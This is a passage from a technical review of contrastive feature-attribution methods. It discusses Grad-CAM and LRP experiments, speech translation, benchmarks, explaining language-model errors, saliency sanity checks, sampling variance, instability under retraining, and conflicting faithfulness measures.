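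The source of the gain is also unclear. In the raw figures, the contrast raised the students' accuracy when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, from 49.8% to 52.3% for gradient times input and from 47.3% to 52.3% for erasure. The adjusted estimates show the opposite, a gain of 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and none when it was wrong. The students were close to guessing when GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable.

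The students also saw explanations of the choices they had to predict, and an explanation can reveal the answer. Yin and Neubig thought this was less of a concern with attribution scores. A stricter test would have withheld the explanations during the final predictions.

### Changing the highlighted features

Researchers can also test an explanation without human participants by changing the highlighted features and rerunning the model. If the features explain why the model chose P rather than Q, changing them should affect that choice. Contrastive methods have shown their largest gains in this kind of test.

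Eriksson and colleagues repeated experiments on the weighted contrast, which subtracts the other classes' scores in proportion to their probabilities. They used a network trained to recognize 200 kinds of bird and kept only pictures for which the runner-up had a probability above 10%. For each picture, they left the regions with positive scores intact and blurred the rest. They then measured one class's share of the combined probability of the top two, which depends only on the margin. The researchers also kept the negative regions instead of the positive ones, and repeated everything with the runner-up as the class to explain. Plain and contrastive maps always left the same number of pixels unblurred. These are the results for Grad-CAM:

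| Regions kept | Share measured | Whole picture | Plain | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the top class | Top class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Negative for the top class | Top class | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Positive for the runner-up | Runner-up | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative for the runner-up | Runner-up | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The contrastive map did better in every row. Keeping the regions it marked as favouring the runner-up raised the runner-up's average share to well above one half, while using the plain map left the share slightly below one half. In the last row, the plain map moved the share in the wrong direction. Replacing the other regions with black or an average colour instead of a blur gave similar results.

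Eriksson and colleagues were not very impressed by this success. The weighted contrast starts from the class's probability, and the test measures a probability, so they considered it obvious that the method would beat one that starts from the logit. Another of their experiments supports this, because each method was best at changing the quantity it explained. They made tiny changes to the pixels of ImageNet photographs, using the scores to decide which way to change each pixel. Following plain gradients raised the class's logit, while following the weighted contrast, or a simple contrast with the top rival, raised its probability and the network's accuracy.

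The test measures the right thing for someone who asks "why P rather than Q?", because that person wants to know about the balance between P and Q. It shows that plain maps miss much of what determines the choice. The objection is fair if the question is which method is better in general. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for text. Changing which score a method explains can change both the ranking of the features and the outcome of a test, so each method needs a test that matches the question it is meant to answer.

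The advantage largely disappeared when one class was much more probable than the rest. Among pictures whose runner-up had a probability below 10%, the top class started with an average probability of 0.985. Keeping the positive regions gave 0.981 with the plain map and 0.979 with the contrastive one, but the starting value left almost no room to rise, so this half of the test could hardly have shown a benefit. Keeping the negative regions still favoured the contrastive map, which gave 0.351, against 0.442 for the plain map. The researchers also tried the contrast on vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Most Grad-CAM maps for these models made no sense. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which traces the attention between patches back to the picture, located objects much better. Adding the contrast made its maps more detailed, especially when the leading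 classes had similar probabilities. The researchers judged these maps only by eye.

Speech translation provides a test with two almost identical outputs. English "curious" becomes "curiosa" in Italian if the speaker is a woman and "curioso" if the speaker is a man. In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) masked random parts of a recording and measured how the probabilities changed, to find which parts lead a translation model to choose one form over the other.

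Their results show why it matters how the contrast is calculated. Many contrastive methods for language subtract the change in the foil's probability from the change in the fact's. Suppose "curiosa" has a probability of 60% and "curioso" 1%. Masking one stretch of sound halves both. Masking another lowers "curiosa" to 30% and raises "curioso" to 2%:

| Masked sound | Fall in the probability of "curiosa" | Difference between the two changes | Fall in the share of "curiosa" |
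|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch | 30 points | 29.5 points | 0 points |
| Second stretch | 30 points | 31 points | 4.6 points |

Only the second stretch affects the choice between the two forms, but the difference in probabilities is nearly the same for both stretches. The foil's probability is so small that subtracting its change barely affects the result. The share of the combined probability, the measure used in the bird test, clearly separates the two stretches.

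Conti and colleagues found the same problem in real recordings. For translation from English to French, maps based on the difference in probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with plain maps, while maps based on the share had a correlation of 0.33. When the researchers deleted the 2% of the sound ranked highest in the difference-based maps, the model produced one of the two forms of the word in fewer than 20% of cases, because they had removed what it needed to translate the word at all. With the share-based maps, it still produced one of the two forms in more than 30% of cases after they had deleted 20% of the sound.

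Deleting the top 5% according to the share-based map switched more than 70% of feminine forms to masculine ones. This figure excludes cases where the model produced some other word. Switches from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues suspect that the model uses the masculine by default. If so, there may be no sound whose removal would produce a feminine form, but they haven't confirmed this.

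### Comparing attribution methods on a contrast

Elisha and colleagues adapted ten attribution methods to contrastive questions and scored them with measures they designed for this purpose. For a question about two classes, they took the network's top class, A, and the next most probable class from the same group, B. A contrastive map shows which pixels favour B over A. They blacked out the top 10% of these pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded the gap between the classes' probabilities, $p_A - p_B$, at each step. The contrastive score summarizes this gap over all the steps, and a higher score is better because removing the evidence for B should leave A further ahead.

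These are the scores for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Contrastive score |
|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) | 25.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 |
| SHAP | 15.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 |

IIA extends Integrated Gradients by collecting gradients in several layers as well as at the input. Score-CAM weights each feature map by its effect on the class score when the map is used to mask the picture. The five methods ranked in the same order for a second convolutional network and on two other sets of photographs.

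Three of the benchmark's four authors also helped to develop IIA, so a test by another group would be more convincing. IIA came only third on an older contrastive measure, and Elisha and colleagues took this as a sign that the older measure was flawed. A surprising result for their own method is weak evidence of that, but they also give other reasons for distrusting the measure, such as its reliance on a threshold that suits some maps better than others.

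The new measure has its own weakness, because a map can score well by avoiding the evidence for A without finding the evidence for B. Suppose the model scores husky (A) 50 points above shih-tzu (B). Covering a patch of fur that favours shih-tzu might widen the gap to 60, covering some grass would leave it at 50, and covering the husky's ears might reduce it to 10. A map that highlights the grass would then score almost as well as the correct one. A second test could expose such a map by blacking out the pixels it marks as favouring A over B and checking whether the gap closes.

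Elisha and colleagues ran every method in its contrastive form, so their scores don't show whether plain maps would have done worse. The scores are more useful for choosing between methods. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients differed by about 9 points on this measure.

In 2024, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared contrastive attributions on a language model, using a test that avoids blank or garbled inputs. They masked the 10% of words with the highest scores and had a second language model fill the gaps so that the text would fit the foil. If the first model's label didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. The better the scores identify the words that matter, the fewer words the second model should need to replace.

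This table shows the average percentage of words masked for 200 texts from each dataset. The model is a version of Gemma-2b that they had trained for each task, and a small model named Pythia-1.4B did the rewriting:

| Contrastive method | SST-2 (two classes) | IMDB (two classes) | AG-News (four classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5% | 29.1% | 42.9% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |
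| Erasure | 35.5% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Random scores | 44.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |

Gradient norms and erasure clearly beat random scores on the two sets of reviews, while Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP did not. The settings may partly explain why these two methods failed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rescaled the fact's and the foil's scores separately before subtracting them, which can distort the contrast, and used only five steps for Integrated Gradients.

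The test also favours some methods because it resembles a search for a counterfactual explanation. The second model can replace a word with anything that fits, so it performs better when the attributions show where the first model is most sensitive. Gradient norms measure this sensitivity.

A foil probably adds little for the reviews, which have only two classes. The news articles have four possible topics, but even the best method needed to mask 42.0% of the words, compared with 44.0% for random scores. With a general-purpose Gemma-2b not trained for the task, no method consistently beat random scores on the news articles.

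### Explaining errors made by language models

Tan and colleagues tested contrastive attribution on the kind of problem a developer might face. They collected wrong answers by small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks and asked why the model had preferred a wrong token to a better one. This required finding the first token at which each answer went wrong and a replacement that would have led the model to a correct answer. Four large language models proposed where the first wrong token was, and people checked the proposals on which at least two of the four agreed.

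Most failures did not yield a usable pair of tokens:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 19.6% |

The usual obstacle was finding a foil, a single replacement token that would have led to a correct answer. The researchers could not find one for about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. Contrasting two tokens is of little use when an answer goes wrong gradually or when the model lacks the ability to recover. Accepting other replacement tokens would make more failures usable, but the foil would then no longer be the start of a correct answer.

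In most of the usable cases outside mathematics, the scores for the input tokens gave a plausible reason for the error. One prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, but the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma. The instruction about commas should have counted strongly against this, but it hardly affected the margin. In a larger model, it did count against the comma. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on relevant tokens.

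For mathematics, the scores often didn't show why the model made a mistake. In one case, a model had correctly worked out that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, but then preferred the digit 0 to 1. Highlighting parts of the prompt can't reveal a mistake in a calculation inside the network. In another case, most of the relevance went to the marker at the start of the input, which carries no information about the problem.

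Two people judged whether the scores "gave a plausible reason", and they often disagreed at first. They independently sorted the cases by how well the scores explained them, and agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the mathematics cases and 47% of the programming cases. After they discussed the categories, agreement on the programming cases rose to 88%. The published results use the later labels, so they partly depend on conventions the two worked out in that discussion.

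A masking test provides more objective evidence. For 60 failures, the researchers masked the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token:

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Failures in which the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Masking about two tokens was enough to change the model's wrong prediction with either version of layer-wise relevance propagation. This could help a developer decide which part of a prompt to rewrite. But the test counted any change away from the wrong token as a success, even a change to another wrong token. It also had no comparison with random masking or non-contrastive attributions, so it can't show how much the contrast contributed.

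Another check suggests that the choice of foil mattered only moderately. For each of 12 failures, the researchers tried three other replacement tokens as foils. On average, 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. This is reassuring for a developer unsure which foil to choose, but it also means much of the list was not specific to one foil.

Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. When a larger model corrected an error, the scores for the instructions, the question and the answer so far all became negative, meaning that they now favoured the better token. The researchers read this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. However, the scores shifted partly because they roughly add up to the margin, which has to become negative when the model switches to the better token. It is more informative to look at how the change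 was distributed across the input. On average, the instructions did not count against the errors in the smallest model but clearly did in the larger ones.

### Where the contrast helped

The contrast helped most when two likely outputs shared much of their evidence, as with similar birds. Keeping the regions that a contrastive map identified as favouring the top bird raised that bird's share by about 15 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for a plain map. In speech translation, the masculine and feminine forms of a word depend on almost the same sounds. A contrast based on the ratio of the two probabilities separated the choice of gender from the choice of word, but one based on their difference did not.

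The plain and contrastive lists were often nearly the same when there were only two classes, a few telltale words or a clear favourite. The benefit of contrastive lists for people was also small, about 1.5 percentage points in the one study that measured it, which used GPT-2. Tan and colleagues worked with much newer language models but did not compute plain attributions for comparison, so the size of the benefit for such models is unknown. Developers can measure it for their own model by computing both lists for a sample of cases. If the lists rank the features in the same order, the foil has not changed which features to mention.

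## How reliable the underlying attribution scores are

Subtracting the foil's scores from the fact's to get a contrast removes some errors in those scores but not others. If an attribution method adds 0.5 to a feature's score for every class, the error cancels. If the method makes separate errors for the two classes, both errors end up in the difference. If it gives nearly the same scores for every class, subtraction leaves almost nothing that answers the question.

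### Scores that ignore the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. The first test replaces the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a new network on pictures with shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of those labels, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same in the first test, it does not depend on what the network has learned.

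Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from both methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model or training data. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later found a programming error that had kept these maps identical even when the early layers were random. But their corrected version of Guided Backpropagation still gave identical maps when they randomized only the last layer.

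For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signed scores had almost no rank correlation with the original ones after the top layers were randomized. The bird in the picture was still recognizable in the absolute values, though. With a black baseline, both methods give black pixels a score of 0, so a bright object stands out from a black background whatever the gradients are. This is another reason to keep the signs when building a contrast.

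The last layer matters most for contrasts. In a typical classifier, all classes share the earlier layers, so only the last layer's weights distinguish the fact's logit from the foil's. A method whose maps stay the same when those weights are randomized cannot show why the fact scored higher than the foil.

The randomization test is better at exposing bad methods than at ranking the rest. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible score, because two random maps have nothing in common. The test therefore favours noisy methods, including gradients in deep networks. When Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture to see how far the prediction fell, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat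 gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomization test.

They also point out that randomizing the top layers of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can make the output depend on it, so an accurate map will leave the lake blank before and after the randomization. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. After the researchers randomized one of its layers, the logits for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate map should stay similar too.

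The outcome also depends on the details of the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results vary with how the weights are randomized. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a later version of the test that averages over noisy copies of the input to get steadier results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal hypothesis test against a randomized network, but calls passing it "a low bar". Binder and colleagues advise using the comparison only to decide whether a method responds to the model, and not to prefer one method to another because its maps changed more.

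### Maps that barely change with the class

A more direct check for contrasts keeps the network fixed and changes the class being explained. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, used LRP to explain the three most probable classes for each picture, and then ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. The maps were "almost identical". In a picture with a zebra and an elephant, the map for each class showed both animals.

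Sixt and colleagues traced this to a rule that passes relevance back only along positive contributions. The rule gives each layer a table of non-negative shares, $Z_l^+$, which says how much of each neuron's relevance goes to each neuron below. The scores at the input are then

$$R = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, r$$

where $r$ is the relevance at the top, which differs between classes. Under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative tables approaches a form in which every column is a multiple of the same list $c$. Whatever $r$ is, the result is then $c$ times some number. Choosing another class can make the map stronger or weaker, but cannot change its pattern.

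A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 80% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 20% to the second, while the second passes 40% and 60%. The fact's relevance starts at the first neuron and the foil's at the second:

| Layers passed | Share of the fact's relevance at the first neuron | Share of the foil's relevance at the first neuron |
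|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 72% | 56% |
| 5 | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| 10 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Each layer shrinks the gap to 40% of its previous size. Suppose the fact's logit is 6 and the foil's is 3. After five layers, the fact's scores are (4.02, 1.98) and the foil's are (1.98, 1.02), so subtraction gives (2.04, 0.96). This result is little more than a scaled-down copy of the map that both classes share, even though it adds up to the margin of 3, as a proper contrast would. Another foil with the same logit would produce almost the same numbers. Attributing the margin directly doesn't help, because starting with a relevance of 6 at the fact's neuron and −3 at the foil's gives the same result.

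If we first rescale each list to add up to 1, the shared pattern cancels and the difference is about (0.01, −0.01). The second feature now seems to favour the foil, although its score was positive in the first calculation. In a deeper network, the difference can be as small as rounding errors, and software that stretches the map to the full colour range will display those errors as vividly as real evidence. When Sixt and colleagues scaled a network's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the second from the first, the difference had an L1 norm of only 0.000371.

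They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, using a similarity measure on which identical pictures score 1. The affected methods, which included Guided Backpropagation and versions of LRP that favour positive contributions, scored close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. This test doesn't alter the network, so Binder and colleagues' objection about partly intact networks doesn't apply, although a noisy method could still pass. DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which doesn't treat positive contributions separately, were not affected because negative relevance prevents the convergence. Methods that use ordinary gradients or only the model's outputs, such as Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, don't have this problem either.

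Gu and colleagues had proposed subtraction to fix this. They computed a second map by spreading the fact's logit over the other classes, which gave both maps the same total, and subtracted it from the first. The resulting map for "zebra" showed only the zebra. They also covered the highest-scoring spot in each picture with a small patch and measured how far the correct class's activation fell. With AlexNet, the drop rose from 0.162 for plain LRP to 0.209 for the better of two contrastive versions. With the deeper VGG16, it rose only from 0.371 to 0.391, and Guided Backpropagation did better than both, at 0.448. This test measures the effect on only one class, so it can't show whether the patch covered evidence for that class rather than another.

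Sixt and colleagues reply that subtraction leaves the underlying convergence in place. The two findings are compatible because each neuron in a convolutional layer responds to a small area, so relevance takes longer to become uniform across a whole picture than within one part of it. Enough variation between regions may survive to separate a zebra from an elephant standing next to it, but not to pick out the details that separate two breeds of dog. Gu and colleagues report that their maps for similar classes remained similar, and people need a contrast most for those classes.

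Newer methods can have the same weakness. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG16, including the one that separates the classes. Maps from the SplitLRP variant still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests that such maps show which input information the network used and are not really scores. If so, they can still help show whether the network used the animal or the background, but subtracting one animal's map from another's won't explain the choice between the two.

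### Random errors in a difference

LIME and the usual approximations of SHAP run the model on random samples of altered inputs, so repeating the calculation gives slightly different scores. The variance of a difference between two scores is

$$\text{Var}(\phi_P - \phi_Q) = \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_Q^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_P\sigma_Q$$

where $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the standard deviations of the two scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors.

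In the loan example, missed payments scored 3.0 for "decline" and 2.8 for "refer", a difference of 0.2, while account age had a difference of 1.8. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 0.3. That is about a tenth of either score for missed payments, which seems harmless. But if the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.09} \approx 0.42$, twice the difference itself:

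| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the wrong sign for missed payments (0.2) | Chance of the wrong sign for account age (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 32% | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 7% | Practically zero |

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the bank would have nearly a one-in-three chance of telling the applicant that her missed payments favoured "refer" when they slightly favoured "decline". The result for account age is reliable whether or not the errors are independent.

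Scoring both classes on the same samples is the simplest way to make the errors correlate. If a sample contains too many altered applications in which missed payments matter a lot, it will inflate both scores, and much of the error will cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Attributing the margin directly has the same effect.

The correlation can also be negative. Missed payments raise the "decline" logit and lower the "approve" logit, so a sample that exaggerates their effect would push the two scores apart. With a correlation of −0.9, the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.58, more than with independent samples. Sharing one sample is still at least as good for the same amount of computation, because separate samples for the two classes take twice as many runs. Spending those extra runs on the shared sample would halve the variance and lower the standard deviation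 to 0.41.

Adding samples reduces the error slowly, because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1, half the difference for missed payments, would take 18 times as many samples if the errors were independent, but only about 1.8 times as many if they correlated at 0.9. A developer can estimate the error without knowing the correlation by repeating the whole contrast with several random seeds and taking the standard deviation of the results. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline have no sampling error because they don't use sampling.

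### Equally good models with different rankings

Even exact scores can change when somebody retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by importance, and prove that no ranking can have all of these properties when features are correlated in a certain way:

- It is faithful to a model, which means that it puts one feature above another whenever that model's attributions do.
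- It is stable, which means that it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete, which here means that it decides every pair of features without ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.)

The proof's only assumption about the models is that two of them order the same pair of features differently. Suppose a bank's data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. One model gives more importance to income, and another, trained on the same data with a different random seed, gives more to the ratio. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models. But to be faithful to the second model, it must put the ratio first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks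 mathematical proofs.

Such pairs of models are common because correlated features can stand in for each other. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on breast cancer data that included the perimeter and area of cell nuclei. The largest values of these two measurements have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed in 48% of comparisons between models. Correlation alone was not enough to cause this, since two other features with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance changed places in only 2% of comparisons. Some of the instability came from testing each model on different cases. With a fixed test set, the number of unstable feature pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

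Their remedy, DASH, is to train many models and average each feature's SHAP importance across them. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the share of reversals within groups of correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7%. Repeating the SHAP calculation on resampled data for a single model left the share at 18.8%, because the differences came from the models, not from errors in estimating the scores.

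The number of models required depends on how close the two features are. To keep reversals to 5%, it must be at least

$$M \geq 2.71 \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap in importance between the two features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. A gap half as large as its standard deviation takes 11 models. For the perimeter and area measurements, the formula gives about 120. The reported share of reversals for that pair was still 30% with 25 models and fell to zero with 50. But the zero probably means little, because there were only 50 models in total and every average of 50 would have used the same ones.

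If two features are interchangeable, averaging gives them a tie, so the remedy gives up completeness. The averaged scores also no longer describe any particular model. Suppose two features always have the same value, and training produces either a model in which the first adds 2 points to the margin or one in which the second does. The contrastive scores are (2, 0) for one model and (0, 2) for the other. Their average, (1, 1), summarizes what the training procedure tends to produce but describes neither model.

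An applicant who asks why the bank's model declined her application rather than referring it is asking about one fixed model. Caraker and colleagues' theorem doesn't make that model's scores wrong, and the bank should not replace them with an average over models it never used. They distinguish explaining one model from explaining what a class of models learns, and stability is relevant to the second aim. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does apply to a fixed model, but it concerns inferences about changed inputs.

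Instability under retraining matters for any claim that should survive retraining, such as "income is what separates referrals from refusals". The proof covers this kind of claim too if retraining can reverse the order of two features in the contrast. Caraker and colleagues argue that using SHAP to check whether a model relies on a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, is a coin flip if the stand-in is correlated with another feature of similar importance. That is a good reason not to apply one audit's result to the next version of the model, but a weaker objection to an audit of the version in use.

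Reporting correlated features as a group avoids much of the problem. In the example with scores of (2, 0) and (0, 2), the two features together contribute 2 points to the margin in both models. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a group's total importance and warning that the order within the group is unstable. Signed contrastive scores can be added, so a bank can do the same for a single application by combining the scores for income and the debt ratio into one entry. Grouping loses some detail about the current model, so a developer debugging it should still look at the separate scores.

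### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods can also rank features differently for the same model and prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into this. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

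Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables of criminal records and credit applications, on news articles and on photographs:

| Data | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Gradient with SmoothGrad; gradient times input with Integrated Gradients | Strong agreement |
| Tables | Gradient or SmoothGrad with gradient times input or Integrated Gradients | Strong disagreement |
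| News articles | Most pairs | Fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position |
| Photographs, scored by region | LIME with Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, scored by pixel | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

One reply is that the methods answer different questions, as they did for $x_1 x_2$. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually "ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

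The study's results for tabular data fit this reply well, because the methods that agreed there are the same ones that agree on a simple linear model. For the model $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input (1, 4), with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient and SmoothGrad both give (3, 2), so they rank the first feature higher. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both give (3, 8), so they rank the second higher. All four results are exact, but the rankings differ because the gradient and SmoothGrad give slopes, while the other two methods give contributions.

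The reply explains less of the disagreement elsewhere. On individual pixels, the other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly, although some of them had agreed on tables. On news articles, gradient-based methods correlated fairly well with one another, even though some measure slopes and others measure contributions. Knowing that two methods answer different questions therefore doesn't tell us how much their scores will differ. The two axes that Elisha and colleagues use to classify questions can't explain these results either, because every method was explaining the same prediction.

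Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, since Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores settled or used far more than the recommended number. They suspect that complex models are harder to summarize, which leads each method to make different errors. Compared with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, neural networks did show similar or stronger disagreement. But the answers to different questions can also differ more for a complex model, so this pattern fits both explanations. A sharper test would use the same output, baseline and way of removing features for every method, and measure how much disagreement remained.

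When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, the participants had no good way to choose between them. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of their answers, they relied on a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree about them. This would spare users the choice, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since two relevance maps can match perfectly because both ignore the class being explained.

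In a contrastive explanation, the scores for the fact and the foil must come from the same method, and the choice of method should depend on what the user wants to know. If the user wants to divide the margin among the features, a gradient that ranks them differently is no reason to doubt the scores, because it measures a different quantity. Disagreement is more worrying between methods that estimate the same quantity. If Kernel SHAP and an exact SHAP calculation give different scores for the same margin, baseline and way of removing features, either the Kernel SHAP estimate needs more samples or one of the programs contains a mistake.

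## Checking one explanation before relying on it

Even a reliable method can produce scores that are wrong or that answer a different question from the one asked. The usual way to check an explanation is to change the input and see whether the model's output changes as the scores imply. There are several ways to do this, and the same explanation can pass one check and fail another.

### Three measures of faithfulness

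Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common measures. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two of them for text. These test a set of features $R$ that the explanation picks out, normally the few with the highest scores:

$$\text{Sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^R)$$

$$\text{Comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

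Here $s(x)$ is the output to explain, $x^R$ is the input with only the features in $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without them. A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the chosen features alone almost preserve the output, and high comprehensiveness, because the output drops without them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) points out that negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident after losing the features that supposedly supported its answer.

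The third measure, infidelity, comes from Yeh and colleagues and tests the scores themselves:

$$\text{Infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $\phi \cdot I$ is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. If the features are on/off and all start on, $I$ is 1 for each feature the tester removes and 0 for the rest, so the predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' scores. Lower infidelity is better because it means the predicted drops are closer to the actual ones.

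Sufficiency and comprehensiveness normally use the probability of the predicted class as $s$, but a test of an answer to "why P rather than Q?" should use the margin.

### How the measures conflict

Suppose a model has two on/off features, both on, and the explanation names only feature 1:

| Model | Output with both | Output with only feature 1 | Output with only feature 2 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
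|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs either feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (perfect) | 0 (worst) |
| Needs both features | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (worst) | 1 (perfect) |

If a model needs only one of two features, keeping feature 1 alone preserves the output, but removing it changes nothing because feature 2 is still there. If the model needs both, removing feature 1 destroys the output, but keeping only feature 1 doesn't preserve it. All four results are correct because "feature 1 was enough" and "the output depended on feature 1" are different claims.

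Infidelity doesn't distinguish the two models, and its value depends on which features the tester removes. SHAP gives each feature ½ in both models. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the predicted drop is ½ and the actual drop is 0 or 1, depending on the model, so infidelity is ¼ for both. If the tester always removes both features, the predicted and actual drops are both 1, so infidelity is 0 for both models.

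The conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness comes from interactions. In a model that adds up separate contributions, removing $R$ costs the contributions of $R$, and keeping only $R$ costs all the others, so

$$\text{Sufficiency}(R) + \text{Comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x')$$

where $x'$ is the input with every feature removed. A set that does well on one measure must then do well on the other. In the additive loan model, account age has a comprehensiveness of 1.8 and a sufficiency of 0.1 for the margin of "decline" over "refer", which add up to 1.9. In the table above, the right-hand side is 1 for both models, but the two measures add up to 0 when either feature is enough and to 2 when the model needs both. A sum that is too small therefore suggests that the named features and the rest can substitute for each other, and one that is too large suggests that they work only together.

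Shanklin and colleagues prove that the three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four on/off features and an output of 20 when all are on:

| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
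| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first gives exactly the drop in output from removing each feature alone, but its top two features by themselves produce an output of only 1. The model is fairly ordinary, since switching on a feature never lowers its output.

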